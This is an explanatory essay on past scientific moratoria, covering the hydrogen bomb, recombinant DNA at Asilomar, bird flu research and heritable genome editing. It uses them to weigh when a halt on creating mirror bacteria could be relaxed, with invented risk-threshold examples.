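In 1950 new calculations suggested that the existing design for a hydrogen bomb would fail, and a panel under Oppenheimer concluded that a working bomb was unlikely within five years. Strauss complained that people who had opposed the bomb on moral grounds were now raising scientific objections instead. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, had refused to work on the bomb because he thought it morally wrong and bad for national security. After the Korean War began in June, he agreed to advise the project, still hoping that the bomb would prove impossible.

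In March 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed a new approach to the hydrogen bomb that removed many of the obstacles. By June Oppenheimer supported it, and Bethe soon joined the effort. Oppenheimer later explained that when you see something "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and argue about its use afterwards. William Foster, the acting Secretary of Defense, wrote in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that the latest developments were "so significant" that the government should reconsider how much effort to devote to the bomb.

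The new idea did not weaken the moral objection, which the committee had made in 1949 while expecting that a bomb would probably work. But technical difficulty had given even officials who did not share the committee's moral view a reason to hold back. Once that reason was gone, opponents were left with arguments that Truman had already rejected. The war in Korea had also weakened their position, and Bethe had always said he might help if the Soviets seemed likely to get the bomb first. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria treated the technical obstacles as time to agree on rules, rather than relying on them as a reason to hold back.

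It is unclear how much the scientists' reluctance delayed the hydrogen bomb. Teller said that with Oppenheimer's moral support it could have been built about four years sooner. Bethe replied that the new approach had depended on an unpredictable inspiration, which more staff would not have produced. Both men had reputations to defend, and the project cannot be rerun with more willing scientists to test their claims.

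In 1952 Oppenheimer and other members of a State Department panel tried one last time to stop the first full test of the hydrogen bomb. They argued that nobody could develop the weapon without testing it, so there might still be time for an agreement with the Soviets. They found no support in Washington. Truman did try to delay the test until after that November's presidential election, to keep it out of the campaign, but gave way when advisers said even a short delay would be wasteful. The test in the Pacific succeeded. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, after hearings in which his opposition to the bomb was a central issue.

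The Soviet device of 1953 turned out to be a mixed design, and the Soviets did not test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955, 20 months after the United States had tested one that a plane could carry. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. The Soviet timetable supports the committee's belief that the United States could safely wait. It does not show that the Soviets would have stopped too, and the American government never offered them the pledge Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

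## What happened when biologists paused their own work?

Biologists have often been able to decide for themselves which experiments to put off, whereas scientists could only advise Truman on the hydrogen bomb. Since 1974 biologists have called for pauses in three fields: recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources; bird flu; and heritable genome editing, which alters embryos, eggs or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. The US government has also twice stopped paying for risky research on viruses and other germs. In every case scientists could already do at least part of what they were giving up, so none is a full example of giving up a line of research before it is possible.

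| Pause | Trigger | What it covered | Length | Compliance | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | New gene-splicing methods | Two kinds of experiment, worldwide | About seven months | No known breach | Scientists voted to resume under safety rules |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Uproar over two studies | Work that would help the virus spread among mammals | A year, instead of 60 days | No known breach | The same scientists declared it over |
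| US virus funding, 2014 | Accidents at federal laboratories | New federal money for some work on flu, SARS and MERS | Three years | Binding on new grants, with exceptions | Case-by-case review replaced it |
| US funding, 2025 | Presidential order | Federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" | About 14 months | Binding on grants | A lasting funding ban replaced it |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | New editing tools | Pregnancies from edited embryos | No fixed end | Broken in 2018 | Unresolved |

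### The letter of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial genes. He also planned to put the combined DNA into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. After consulting other colleagues, Berg put off the *E. coli* part of the experiment (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Nobody had yet published an experiment of this kind, so Berg's private decision was closer to giving up a line of research before it was possible than anything that followed.

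A new enzyme soon made it much easier to cut and join DNA. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to combine two sets of genes and put them into bacteria. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone called out. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

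In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. For a third kind, which used DNA from animals, they asked only for care. They admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and might be delaying worthwhile science.

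The halt would last until scientists had either assessed the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria set a stricter condition, because they would not accept containment as a reason to go ahead.

Boyer and Cohen, two of the 11 who signed the letter, applied for a patent on their technique the same year, according to Clark (2025) in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes in the field at the time. The patent makes it less likely that they exaggerated the danger, but it also gave them a reason to want a short pause.

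The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, promised to stop the experiments of the first kind that he was already doing. He also sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memo arguing for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, who studied gut infections in London, was angry because a word missing from the version in *Nature* made it look as if the committee had banned his long-running research.

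Nobody inspected laboratories, so it is hard to check whether scientists "universally" observed the pause. But few laboratories could do the work, and scientists who broke the pause would have had to reveal it to get credit for their results. Without those conditions, even a modest agreement could fail. In 1972 the NIH began asking researchers who received samples of certain hybrid viruses to sign a promise to take precautions, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke it.

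### What happened at Asilomar

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, most of them molecular biologists Berg had chosen. Alexander Capron, a law professor who attended, remembers scientists queuing for a payphone during the breaks to tell colleagues about advances they had just heard of. They were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work", he said in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025).

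Three working groups had drafted recommendations, and the arguments began on the second day. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without the strict rules that one group proposed. Maxine Singer, an organiser, asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, pressed the audience on whether anyone thought the work carried no risk. He also argued for biological containment, the use of microbes that can't survive outside the laboratory.

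On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists how they might be liable if something went wrong. One lawyer suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over their experiments. The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and in the morning the meeting agreed by a large majority that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the letter.

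The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. The general pause had lasted about seven months. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) instead dates the pause from 1974 to 1976, when the NIH issued its full guidelines. The later end date makes some sense because the meeting had agreed that certain experiments should still not go ahead.

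Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, helped organise the 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting that produced the entreaty on mirror life. He thinks many people now remember Asilomar too flatteringly, as the time when scientists saw a danger and responsibly restrained themselves. "In fact, it was incredibly messy and human," he said in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. He said the participants hardly discussed the people the technology would affect, and did not start to set guidelines until the lawyers brought up liability.

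One of the four non-scientists at the meeting supports part of this in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), where he recalls that their job was to explain how severely society would punish scientists if a dangerous organism escaped. But Fredrickson's day-by-day account suggests that Campos overstates his case a little on the timing. The working groups had begun preparing their recommendations in November and were already arguing over them on the second day. The lawyers seem to have made the scientists more determined to agree, but not to have given them the idea of making rules.

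According to Clark, Campos says that people tell the story of Asilomar in three competing ways: as a model of responsibility, as scientists needlessly disrupting their own work, and as an elite trying to avoid outside regulation. There is evidence for the third version. On the third morning the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The participants did not formally discuss it. The Center for Genetics and Society, which has publicised a recent critique of Asilomar, likewise says the meeting's legacy lies more in the idea that scientists should govern themselves than in its rules.

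The scientists were still regulated. They asked the NIH for guidelines in 1974, and their agreement at Asilomar became the basis of federal rules that annoyed many of them for years.

### How the NIH relaxed its rules

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to a sealed facility where scientists handled everything through gloves built into the cabinets. They also set three levels of biological containment and listed forbidden experiments. The rules were mandatory only for laboratories with NIH funding, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily. Fredrickson, the NIH director, explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he could not wait any longer because the promises made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists".

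The public also became involved. On the day the NIH rules came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held an angry televised hearing on whether to ban the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). One protest sign read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. The council stopped the riskier work and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH rules with a few additions.

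By then the NIH rules needed revision, which Fredrickson says was clear within six months. He thought the molecular biologists who wrote them should have involved more experts on infection, who knew that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments, was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. K-12 was a weakened laboratory strain descended from a sample taken from a patient in the 1920s.

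Specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to review the evidence. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reports that they agreed K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a germ that causes disease. Anderson and a British colleague had already presented some of the evidence at Asilomar. Their experiments suggested that K-12 was unlikely to pass genes to other gut bacteria, but the participants had little time to consider what this meant. The estimate of the danger fell partly because researchers learned more and partly because people with the right expertise had time to study what was already known.

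Berg changed his mind too. In *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)*, he called the earlier fears "exaggerated and unwarranted". He noted that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm, and that the altered organisms scientists had tested competed poorly with their ordinary relatives. By 1978 he no longer worried about most of this research. He thought he and his colleagues would not have asked for a pause if they had known all this in 1974, but could hardly have done otherwise with what they knew then.

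The NIH was slow to revise the rules after the estimate changed. It had not included a procedure for revising them. Its committee began work on a new version in January 1977 and proposed one that September. Fredrickson's advisers held a public hearing in December, and further meetings of specialists on viruses and plant diseases led to more changes. The NIH published another draft in July 1978 and sent it to more than 2,500 people. After a second hearing and 170 written responses, the new rules took effect on 2 January 1979. The guidelines had by then been "practically frozen", as Fredrickson put it, for two and a half years while the science advanced.

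The revised rules let scientists do most experiments with less containment and exempted some of the least risky ones. The NIH added people from outside the field to its committee and required local safety committees to include members of the public. It also created a regular way to change the rules, with public notice, an open meeting and a decision by the NIH. Fredrickson had wanted the rules' "eventual elimination" to be possible once nobody needed them.

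After that, the NIH quickly loosened its restrictions. Johnson (1982) lists the changes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a report for the Congressional Research Service. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with K-12, which scientists used in about 80% of studies, and let scientists notify only a local committee about many of these experiments. It loosened the rules again that November. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few similar organisms.

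David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell, another biologist, proposed making the remaining rules a voluntary code. The NIH committee considered several versions and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions that received NIH money. Some experiments would still need approval in advance. The NIH accepted this in April. Less than eight years after scientists had asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments, most of the work was exempt from the rules, though some controls remained on the rest.

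The early changes to the rules depended more on expert review and the lack of accidents than on formal safety tests. The NIH did not publish its first plan for a programme of risk experiments until April 1979, after the first big relaxation, although it had already started a study on a virus. Opponents had sued to stop that study, but a judge rejected their request in March 1978. Talbot says the tests provided part of the scientific support for later changes.

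Grist, an environmental magazine, draws on the historian Susan Wright to argue that the planners of the tests deliberately chose weakened bacteria that were unlikely to do harm. According to a transcript, one of them said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology." The magazine adds that some test animals developed tumours anyway. The account is partisan, but its complaint about the tests' design deserves an answer. Weakened bacteria were a reasonable choice for testing whether the experiments allowed under the rules were safe, because those experiments used such bacteria. But a good result with weakened bacteria could not show that recombinant DNA was safe in every organism.

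The NIH mostly respected this limit. It eased restrictions on work with K-12 first and kept tighter rules for less familiar organisms and some viral DNA. By 1983, Talbot could cite ten years of experiments in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated harm. This was good evidence that the work was safe as scientists had done it, much of it under precautions.

There was also political and commercial pressure to relax the rules. Members of the 95th Congress (1977–78) proposed at least a dozen bills to regulate the research, and scientists lobbied hard against them. None of the bills passed. Drug companies wanted to use the new methods to make insulin and growth hormone. Commercial pressure probably affected how quickly the rules were relaxed, but biological evidence had changed the estimate for K-12, and that evidence has held up since.

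Fredrickson later warned against judging what the scientists did in 1975 by the absence of disasters, because they could not have known how things would turn out. The case shows that people can loosen restraint gradually as evidence comes in. But unlike researchers on mirror bacteria, the biologists already had the technique and the organisms, so they could do the safer experiments and learn from them.

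### The bird flu pauses

The scientists who paused bird flu research in 2012 had already done the ferret experiments that caused the alarm. Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported that the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* on 20 December 2011 to hold back details of the experiments, and that the scientists announced a 60-day pause a month later.

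The biologists agreed not to do new work that would help highly dangerous H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals. They also agreed to stop experiments with the live viruses that could already spread this way, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Other work on bird flu could continue. The researchers said they wanted to give governments and organisations time to find "the best solutions", in a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

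The researchers do not seem to have doubted that their work should continue. *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research* describes one purpose as giving them time to explain the work's benefits and the safety measures already in place. They extended the pause so that governments and institutions could review laboratory safety and security. After almost eight months, the article argued that scientists with approval should resume because the research was essential for preparing for a pandemic. By then both disputed papers had been published, so the pause held back new experiments without withholding the earlier results.

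In January 2013 Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared the pause over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They wrote that its aims had been met "in some countries" and were close to being met in others. Scientists with American funding still had to wait for new government rules. There is no known breach of the pause, but few laboratories did this work, and the people running the main ones had signed the statement. The same people decided when they had done enough to resume.

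The NIH's rules on recombinant DNA were relaxed because the danger was shown to be smaller than first thought, but this pause ended because the researchers thought governments had better safeguards in place. No one had shown that the experiments were less dangerous, so critics who believed they were not worth the risk had no reason to be satisfied.

The US government imposed the next halt. In 2014 workers at federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and a dangerous flu virus, and staff at the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The halt affected about 20 projects at first, but the NIH later let roughly half continue, including work on MERS that researchers said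 they needed to develop treatments.

The government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and in 2016 its biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small share of such research was risky enough to need extra oversight. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a review of individual proposals. By early 2019 officials had approved new bird flu projects at both laboratories behind the 2011 dispute, without announcing it. The secrecy angered some scientists who had accepted the new system, because they could not check how the reviewers had weighed the risks.

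The COVID-19 pandemic and the argument over whether it began in a laboratory revived the issue. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, at least until the White House had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days. The NIH then suspended dozens of studies, and some researchers complained that the criteria were unclear. The new policy was not final until July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and it did not restore funding for the banned category.

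Two of these pauses ended with permission to resume, and one ended with a longer-lasting ban. Two laboratories had already demonstrated the basic ability with bird flu, so scientists and officials at most held back further versions of it. The new policy's ban on funding mirror organisms is the exception, because nobody has yet made one.

### The genome-editing pause and its breach

Heritable genome editing was closer to a case of scientists giving up research before it was possible. In early 2015 nobody had made a baby from an edited embryo, but CRISPR, a fairly cheap and precise tool for changing DNA, had made it seem possible. Two groups published appeals within a week of each other that March. In *Nature*, Edward Lanphier and four colleagues, some of whom worked on genome editing for patients, asked scientists not to edit human embryos, eggs or sperm, even in research. They feared that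 a public backlash would hinder work on treatments that do not affect later generations.

The other group, writing in *Science*, included Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, and Berg and Baltimore, more than 40 years after their first letter. The group strongly discouraged anyone from trying to make edited babies but wanted laboratory research to continue. A month later a Chinese team reported that it had edited human embryos that could not develop into babies. The wider restraint that Lanphier's group wanted had failed almost at once, though the team had done the work before the appeals came out.

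Only the halt on starting pregnancies remained. The organisers of an international summit in December 2015 said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was societal consensus, a condition Charo later found too vague. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies was somewhat more permissive, saying that clinical trials might be acceptable in future for serious diseases, under strict conditions and oversight.

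In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biologist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors can already prevent parents from passing the virus to their children. His data suggested the edits had not worked as he intended. A third child was born later. Several scientists outside China had known about his plans, but none had stopped him or raised concerns publicly. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

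He Jiankui did not need to invent a new technology. CRISPR was widely available, and fertility clinics already knew how to put an embryo into a womb. Once researchers could edit embryos, many people could do each step, and the pause was meant to stop them from combining the two. Getting from today's mirror molecules to a mirror bacterium would take many more difficult steps, so a single scientist would find it much harder to surprise everyone.

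The breach did not immediately lead to a firmer ban. The organisers of a second summit, meeting in Hong Kong when the news came out, condemned what He had done but also called for a "responsible translational pathway", meaning an acceptable route towards using the method in patients. In March 2019 Eric Lander, a geneticist in Massachusetts, and 17 others from seven countries responded in *Nature* by calling for a moratorium. Berg signed this call too.

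Lander's group wanted countries to ban all attempts to make edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Laboratory research could continue. After the ban, a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries, and established that the use was justified and had broad support at home. These conditions were more precise than the summit's condition of societal consensus, but a country that disagreed could still go ahead. Doudna did not sign. She preferred strict regulation to a moratorium that might last indefinitely and offer no route to responsible use.

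The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, still called heritable editing unacceptable. In May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year international moratorium. They had a commercial interest in it, though this does not make their safety concerns wrong. An accident with an edited baby could turn patients and regulators against their own treatments, so some companies stood to gain from restraint, unlike in the case of recombinant DNA, which the drug industry wanted.

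In 2025, however, several American start-ups announced that they wanted to develop heritable editing to prevent disease. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from backers including the technology executives Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, set out to correct disease-causing mutations in embryos. Both said they would begin with research and try to establish safety before any pregnancy, so they could claim to be respecting the central demand of 2015. But they were raising money for a use that the ten-year moratorium would rule out.

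Many countries ban heritable editing outright. Since late 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The companies therefore cannot legally run such a trial in the United States, but the restriction lapses unless Congress renews it each year.

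## How much should a lower risk estimate loosen a halt?

The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA once biologists decided that most of the work was safer than they had feared. The estimated danger from mirror bacteria may fall too, and some scientists think it should already be lower. But a lower estimate is a reason to go ahead only if it is low enough, and how low it must be depends on what people stand to gain and lose.

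Decision theorists would start by comparing the benefit of going ahead with the expected harm. Let B be the extra benefit of going ahead compared with the best alternative, H the harm a catastrophe would do, and p the probability that going ahead causes one. The expected harm is p times H, so going ahead makes sense only if p is below the threshold B/H.

As an invented example, suppose B is 1 and H is 10,000 in the same units, so the threshold is 0.01%. If p is 10%, the expected harm is 1,000 times the benefit. If new research cuts p to 1%, the expected harm is still 100 times the benefit, so the decision stays the same. The estimate would have to fall to 0.01%, a thousandth of its original value, before there was a reason to reconsider.

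Safer substitutes lower the threshold further. If chemists learn to get nine-tenths of the benefit without mirror bacteria, the bacteria add only 0.1 and the threshold drops to 0.001%. So an advance in chemistry can strengthen the case for a halt even if nobody learns anything new about the danger. Something like this already applies to mirror life, since people at the National Academies workshop saw "significant beneficial opportunities and few risks" in mirror molecules. Waiting can also be a substitute. If scientists could make the bacteria ten years later and still get most of the benefit, B is only the value of having them ten years sooner.

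Andrew Ellington, the biochemist who doubts the danger, told Makin for *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that he was not very worried about a mostly unknown threat 30 years away "versus the good that can be done now". But much of that good comes from mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells, which a halt on mirror bacteria would not restrict. His point applies more to precursor research, where a lower risk estimate can change the decision.

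Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mirror ribosome is worth 5 because it would make some drugs cheaper, and that there is a 1% chance it leads someone to make a mirror bacterium that nobody would otherwise have made. If such a bacterium has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, the ribosome's expected harm is 1% of 10% of 10,000, which is 10. That exceeds the benefit, so scientists should not make the ribosome. If the 10% falls to 1%, the expected harm is 1 and they should make it, though the same revision would not change the decision on the organism itself. A falling risk estimate should therefore loosen a halt first for the useful work furthest from the organism.

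### Can the harm be too large for the rule?

In most dangerous fields, governments can limit the damage when someone breaks the rules, for example by treating the sick or cleaning up. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that mirror life is different because failure "literally could be" the end of the world. David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, also expects the harm to be close to all or nothing. If human immune systems could not cope with mirror bacteria, other mammals' probably couldn't either, and an infection spreading through wild animals would be very hard to stop. He thinks tens of millions of deaths are about as likely as tens of thousands.

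If H is large enough, the rule forbids almost anything. Someone who counts extinction as infinitely bad gets a threshold of zero, and then no evidence could be reassuring enough. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that this kind of reasoning also works against caution, because anyone can imagine a way for the precaution to end in catastrophe. Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, has the same flaw, because other possible gods might punish the believer.

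The case against mirror bacteria doesn't need an infinite H. Counting only people alive today, the worst outcome is about eight billion deaths. If mirror bacteria would save 80,000 lives that nothing else could save (another invented figure), the threshold is 0.001%. This is strict, but evidence could in principle show that the risk is below it. Counting everyone who might live in the future makes the threshold far lower, perhaps lower than any probability a scientist could ever establish. So two people who agree about all the biology can still disagree about whether a halt should ever end.

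Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against serious harm before anyone has proved it. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. A stronger version came out of a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. University of Copenhagen's *Precautionary principle* draws four implications from it, two of which are that whoever proposes an activity should have to prove it safe and that decision-makers should consider alternatives, including doing nothing.

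The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. Acting and not acting both carry risks, so a rule against every unproven risk forbids both. Banning a new drug, for instance, protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. Sunstein later defended a narrower principle for catastrophes.

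The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in reply, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when the probabilities are unknown or unreliable, people would gain relatively little by taking the chance, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. The threat must also be realistic, which rules out the imaginary catastrophes that troubled Manson.

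Mirror bacteria fit Gardiner's conditions unusually well, as long as the substitutes are as good as chemists expect. Recombinant DNA fitted them badly because its possible gains were so large. The mirror ribosome is somewhere between the two. Sunstein's objection has some force there, since a halt might leave patients without a drug.

The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* defends precaution more combatively. It blames much of the opposition on vested interests worried about short-term costs, and on scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something is harmful. Both kinds of opponent exist, but Sunstein's argument doesn't depend on the motives of whoever makes it.

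### What if the probability is a guess?

The rule needs a number for p, and hardly anyone has offered one for mirror bacteria. The University of Kent published a poll of 125 people at a workshop, including biosafety officers, life scientists, ethicists and congressional staff. Asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36% answered "don't know", 27% "moderately risky", 18% "very risky", 16% "extremely risky" and 3% "slightly risky". Nobody chose "not risky at all". Answers like "moderately risky" don't give a value for p that the rule could use. Asked whether to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms, 42% were unsure.

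A commenter on *Biological risk from the mirror world* estimated a less than 1% chance that a mirror copy of a bacterium would be a meaningfully more serious threat to people than the original. This estimate leaves out crops and ecosystems. It is also too imprecise to decide by, because 0.5% and 0.005% are both less than 1% but lead to opposite decisions under the invented threshold of 0.01%.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* quotes Ellington as saying that with so much unknown, it is "very difficult for us to do risk assessment". That is fair, but it doesn't favour going ahead. When the benefit (B) is small and the possible harm (H) is huge, a person who can't tell whether the probability of harm (p) is 10% or 0.1% still knows enough to decline.

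Manheim gave one of the few explicit estimates in the week after the 2024 technical report came out. He put the probability that mirror bacteria would be a global threat by default, leaving out deliberate misuse, at about 10%, and he expected that number to change greatly. He isn't a biologist, and the report had raised his estimate from effectively zero.

He went no higher than 10% partly because several apparently unrelated uncertainties would all have to turn out badly. He also compared mirror bacteria with earlier scares, such as runaway nanotechnology and the hole in the ozone layer, and thought the danger would probably turn out to be either smaller than it seemed or cheap to deal with. The ozone layer is an awkward example, since that danger was real and shrank because governments restricted the chemicals responsible.

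### Why a likely fall is no reason to relax

Manheim also expected his estimate to fall, for a reason he credits to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. (Ord didn't recall the argument when Manheim asked, but believed he had made it at some point.) Suppose experts identify ten new dangers and give each a 10% chance of being real. If the experts are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, nine will turn out to be false alarms, and the estimate for each of those will fall from 10% to zero. Most new risks will therefore look exaggerated in hindsight.

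A halt shouldn't be loosened now just because the risk estimate will probably fall later. Suppose experts give each of ten dangers a 10% chance of being real, and one turns out to be real. Nine estimates will fall to zero and one will rise to 100%, so the average will still be 10%. Similarly, a patient with a 10% chance of cancer shouldn't cancel a biopsy just because the result will probably be good. If the estimate for mirror bacteria is 10% today, then 10% is the number to compare with the threshold today, however likely it is to be lower in 2035.

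The argument also concerns the final estimate, and the next study can easily move the estimate the other way. Suppose a test has a 90% chance of raising the estimate from 10% to 11% and a 10% chance of cutting it to 1%. The average is still 10%, but the estimate will most likely rise slightly. Manheim adds that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of revising upwards should already have raised the estimate, which overstates the point because it is true only of the final answer, not of each step towards it.

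All of this assumes that the risk estimates are well calibrated, which nobody can check for a wholly new kind of danger. Critics have made the same complaint about Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century. Someone who thinks experts habitually exaggerate new risks should start with a lower estimate. This is a different argument from Ord's, and it needs evidence that experts do exaggerate.

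If Ord is right, nine out of ten reasonable halts would look like overreactions to people who judge them by how they turned out.

### Who has to prove what?

Like the Wingspread statement, the 2024 article and the Asilomar entreaty put the burden of proof on an activity's proponents, in this case whoever wants to make mirror life. Drug companies face a similar burden, but a regulator tells them what kinds of trial it expects and then judges the results. For mirror bacteria there is no regulator and no list of trials, and both documents leave open who would judge the evidence.

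Scientists alone can't settle this, because the threshold depends on B and H as well as p. An immunologist can estimate how well white blood cells would cope, but has no special authority on how many drugs would justify a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that society should work out the "trade-offs and acceptable levels of risk". Until it does, two panels could reach opposite but well-argued verdicts from the same results.

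The worst difficulty is that the decisive experiment, making a mirror bacterium and watching how it behaves, is the one the halt forbids. Cooper and Sweere think direct experiments are "best avoided" because of the risk of escape. Even if nothing escaped, the experiment would leave behind a working method that others could use. Issues in Science and Technology argues that malicious groups can't do the long and expensive foundational research themselves and would depend on legitimate scientists doing it first.

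Under the threshold rule, scientists could therefore justify the decisive experiment only when they were already nearly certain that it was safe, and by then they would hardly need it. The "unless" in both pledges therefore allows much less than it seems to. A critic could fairly call this a permanent ban with a nominal exception. Someone who thinks mirror bacteria have little to offer could accept that description and still support the ban. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who first raised the alarm, already thinks the pause might have to be indefinite.

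### What indirect tests could settle

The exception has some practical value if indirect evidence counts. Paul-Enguerrand Fady's group at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has drawn up a list of questions, supported by grants, that researchers could answer without bringing mirror life any closer. He told Ireland the aim was to be able to say that the risk "is, or isn't, as high as we thought".

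Cooper and Sweere describe several such studies in general terms. Researchers could extend the feeding experiments with mirror-image food to see how ordinary bacteria adapt to it. They could measure how far the things that kill bacteria, such as predators, rival microbes and immune cells, depend on handedness. They could test more antibiotics on mirror-image targets. Cooper and Sweere also want more work on whether the many substances in a natural environment would poison a mirror organism. The limited research so far suggests that this kind of poisoning happens only at concentrations not found in nature. (Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund.)

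Manheim suggests checking whether mirror-image antibiotics are safe for people. Good results would reduce H more than p, because the drugs would help doctors treat an outbreak without making one less likely. The drugs would do little for wild animals or forests.

Indirect tests could more easily support keeping a halt than justify lifting it. To cause a catastrophe, a mirror bacterium would have to find food, survive outside the laboratory and escape most of what kills bacteria. Strong evidence that it would fail at any one of these would greatly lower the risk estimate, but the evidence would have to cover more than one species. Esvelt says the main uncertainty now is which bacterium would be most dangerous, so reassuring results for *E. coli* would settle little if someone could make a mirror version of another species. The NIH could exempt K-12 and keep its rules for other organisms because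 laboratories already had K-12. But scientists who learned to make a harmless mirror bacterium would have learned most of what they needed to make another kind.

The results are also hard to combine. Cooper and Sweere explain that if the parts of the immune system work in parallel, those that still function could compensate for those that don't, but if they work in series, a single failure could disable a whole line of defence. Tests on one immune cell or one molecule at a time might miss these effects, so even a dozen reassuring results could lead to the wrong conclusion.

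The organisers of the Kent workshop propose "evidence gates", scientific milestones chosen in advance that would trigger a reassessment. They want "checkpoints rather than chokepoints", according to the University of Kent. Slides from the National Academies workshop similarly present each technical barrier on the way to mirror life as a place to pause, and scientists could move these pause points as they learned more. Choosing the gates early makes it harder for either side to dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards. However, laboratories could pass one gate after another, each a small and defensible step, until little is left to forbid. Gates would protect better if failing one ended work on that route, and if the criteria for passing measured danger rather than technical progress.

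### Reassurance that nobody has checked

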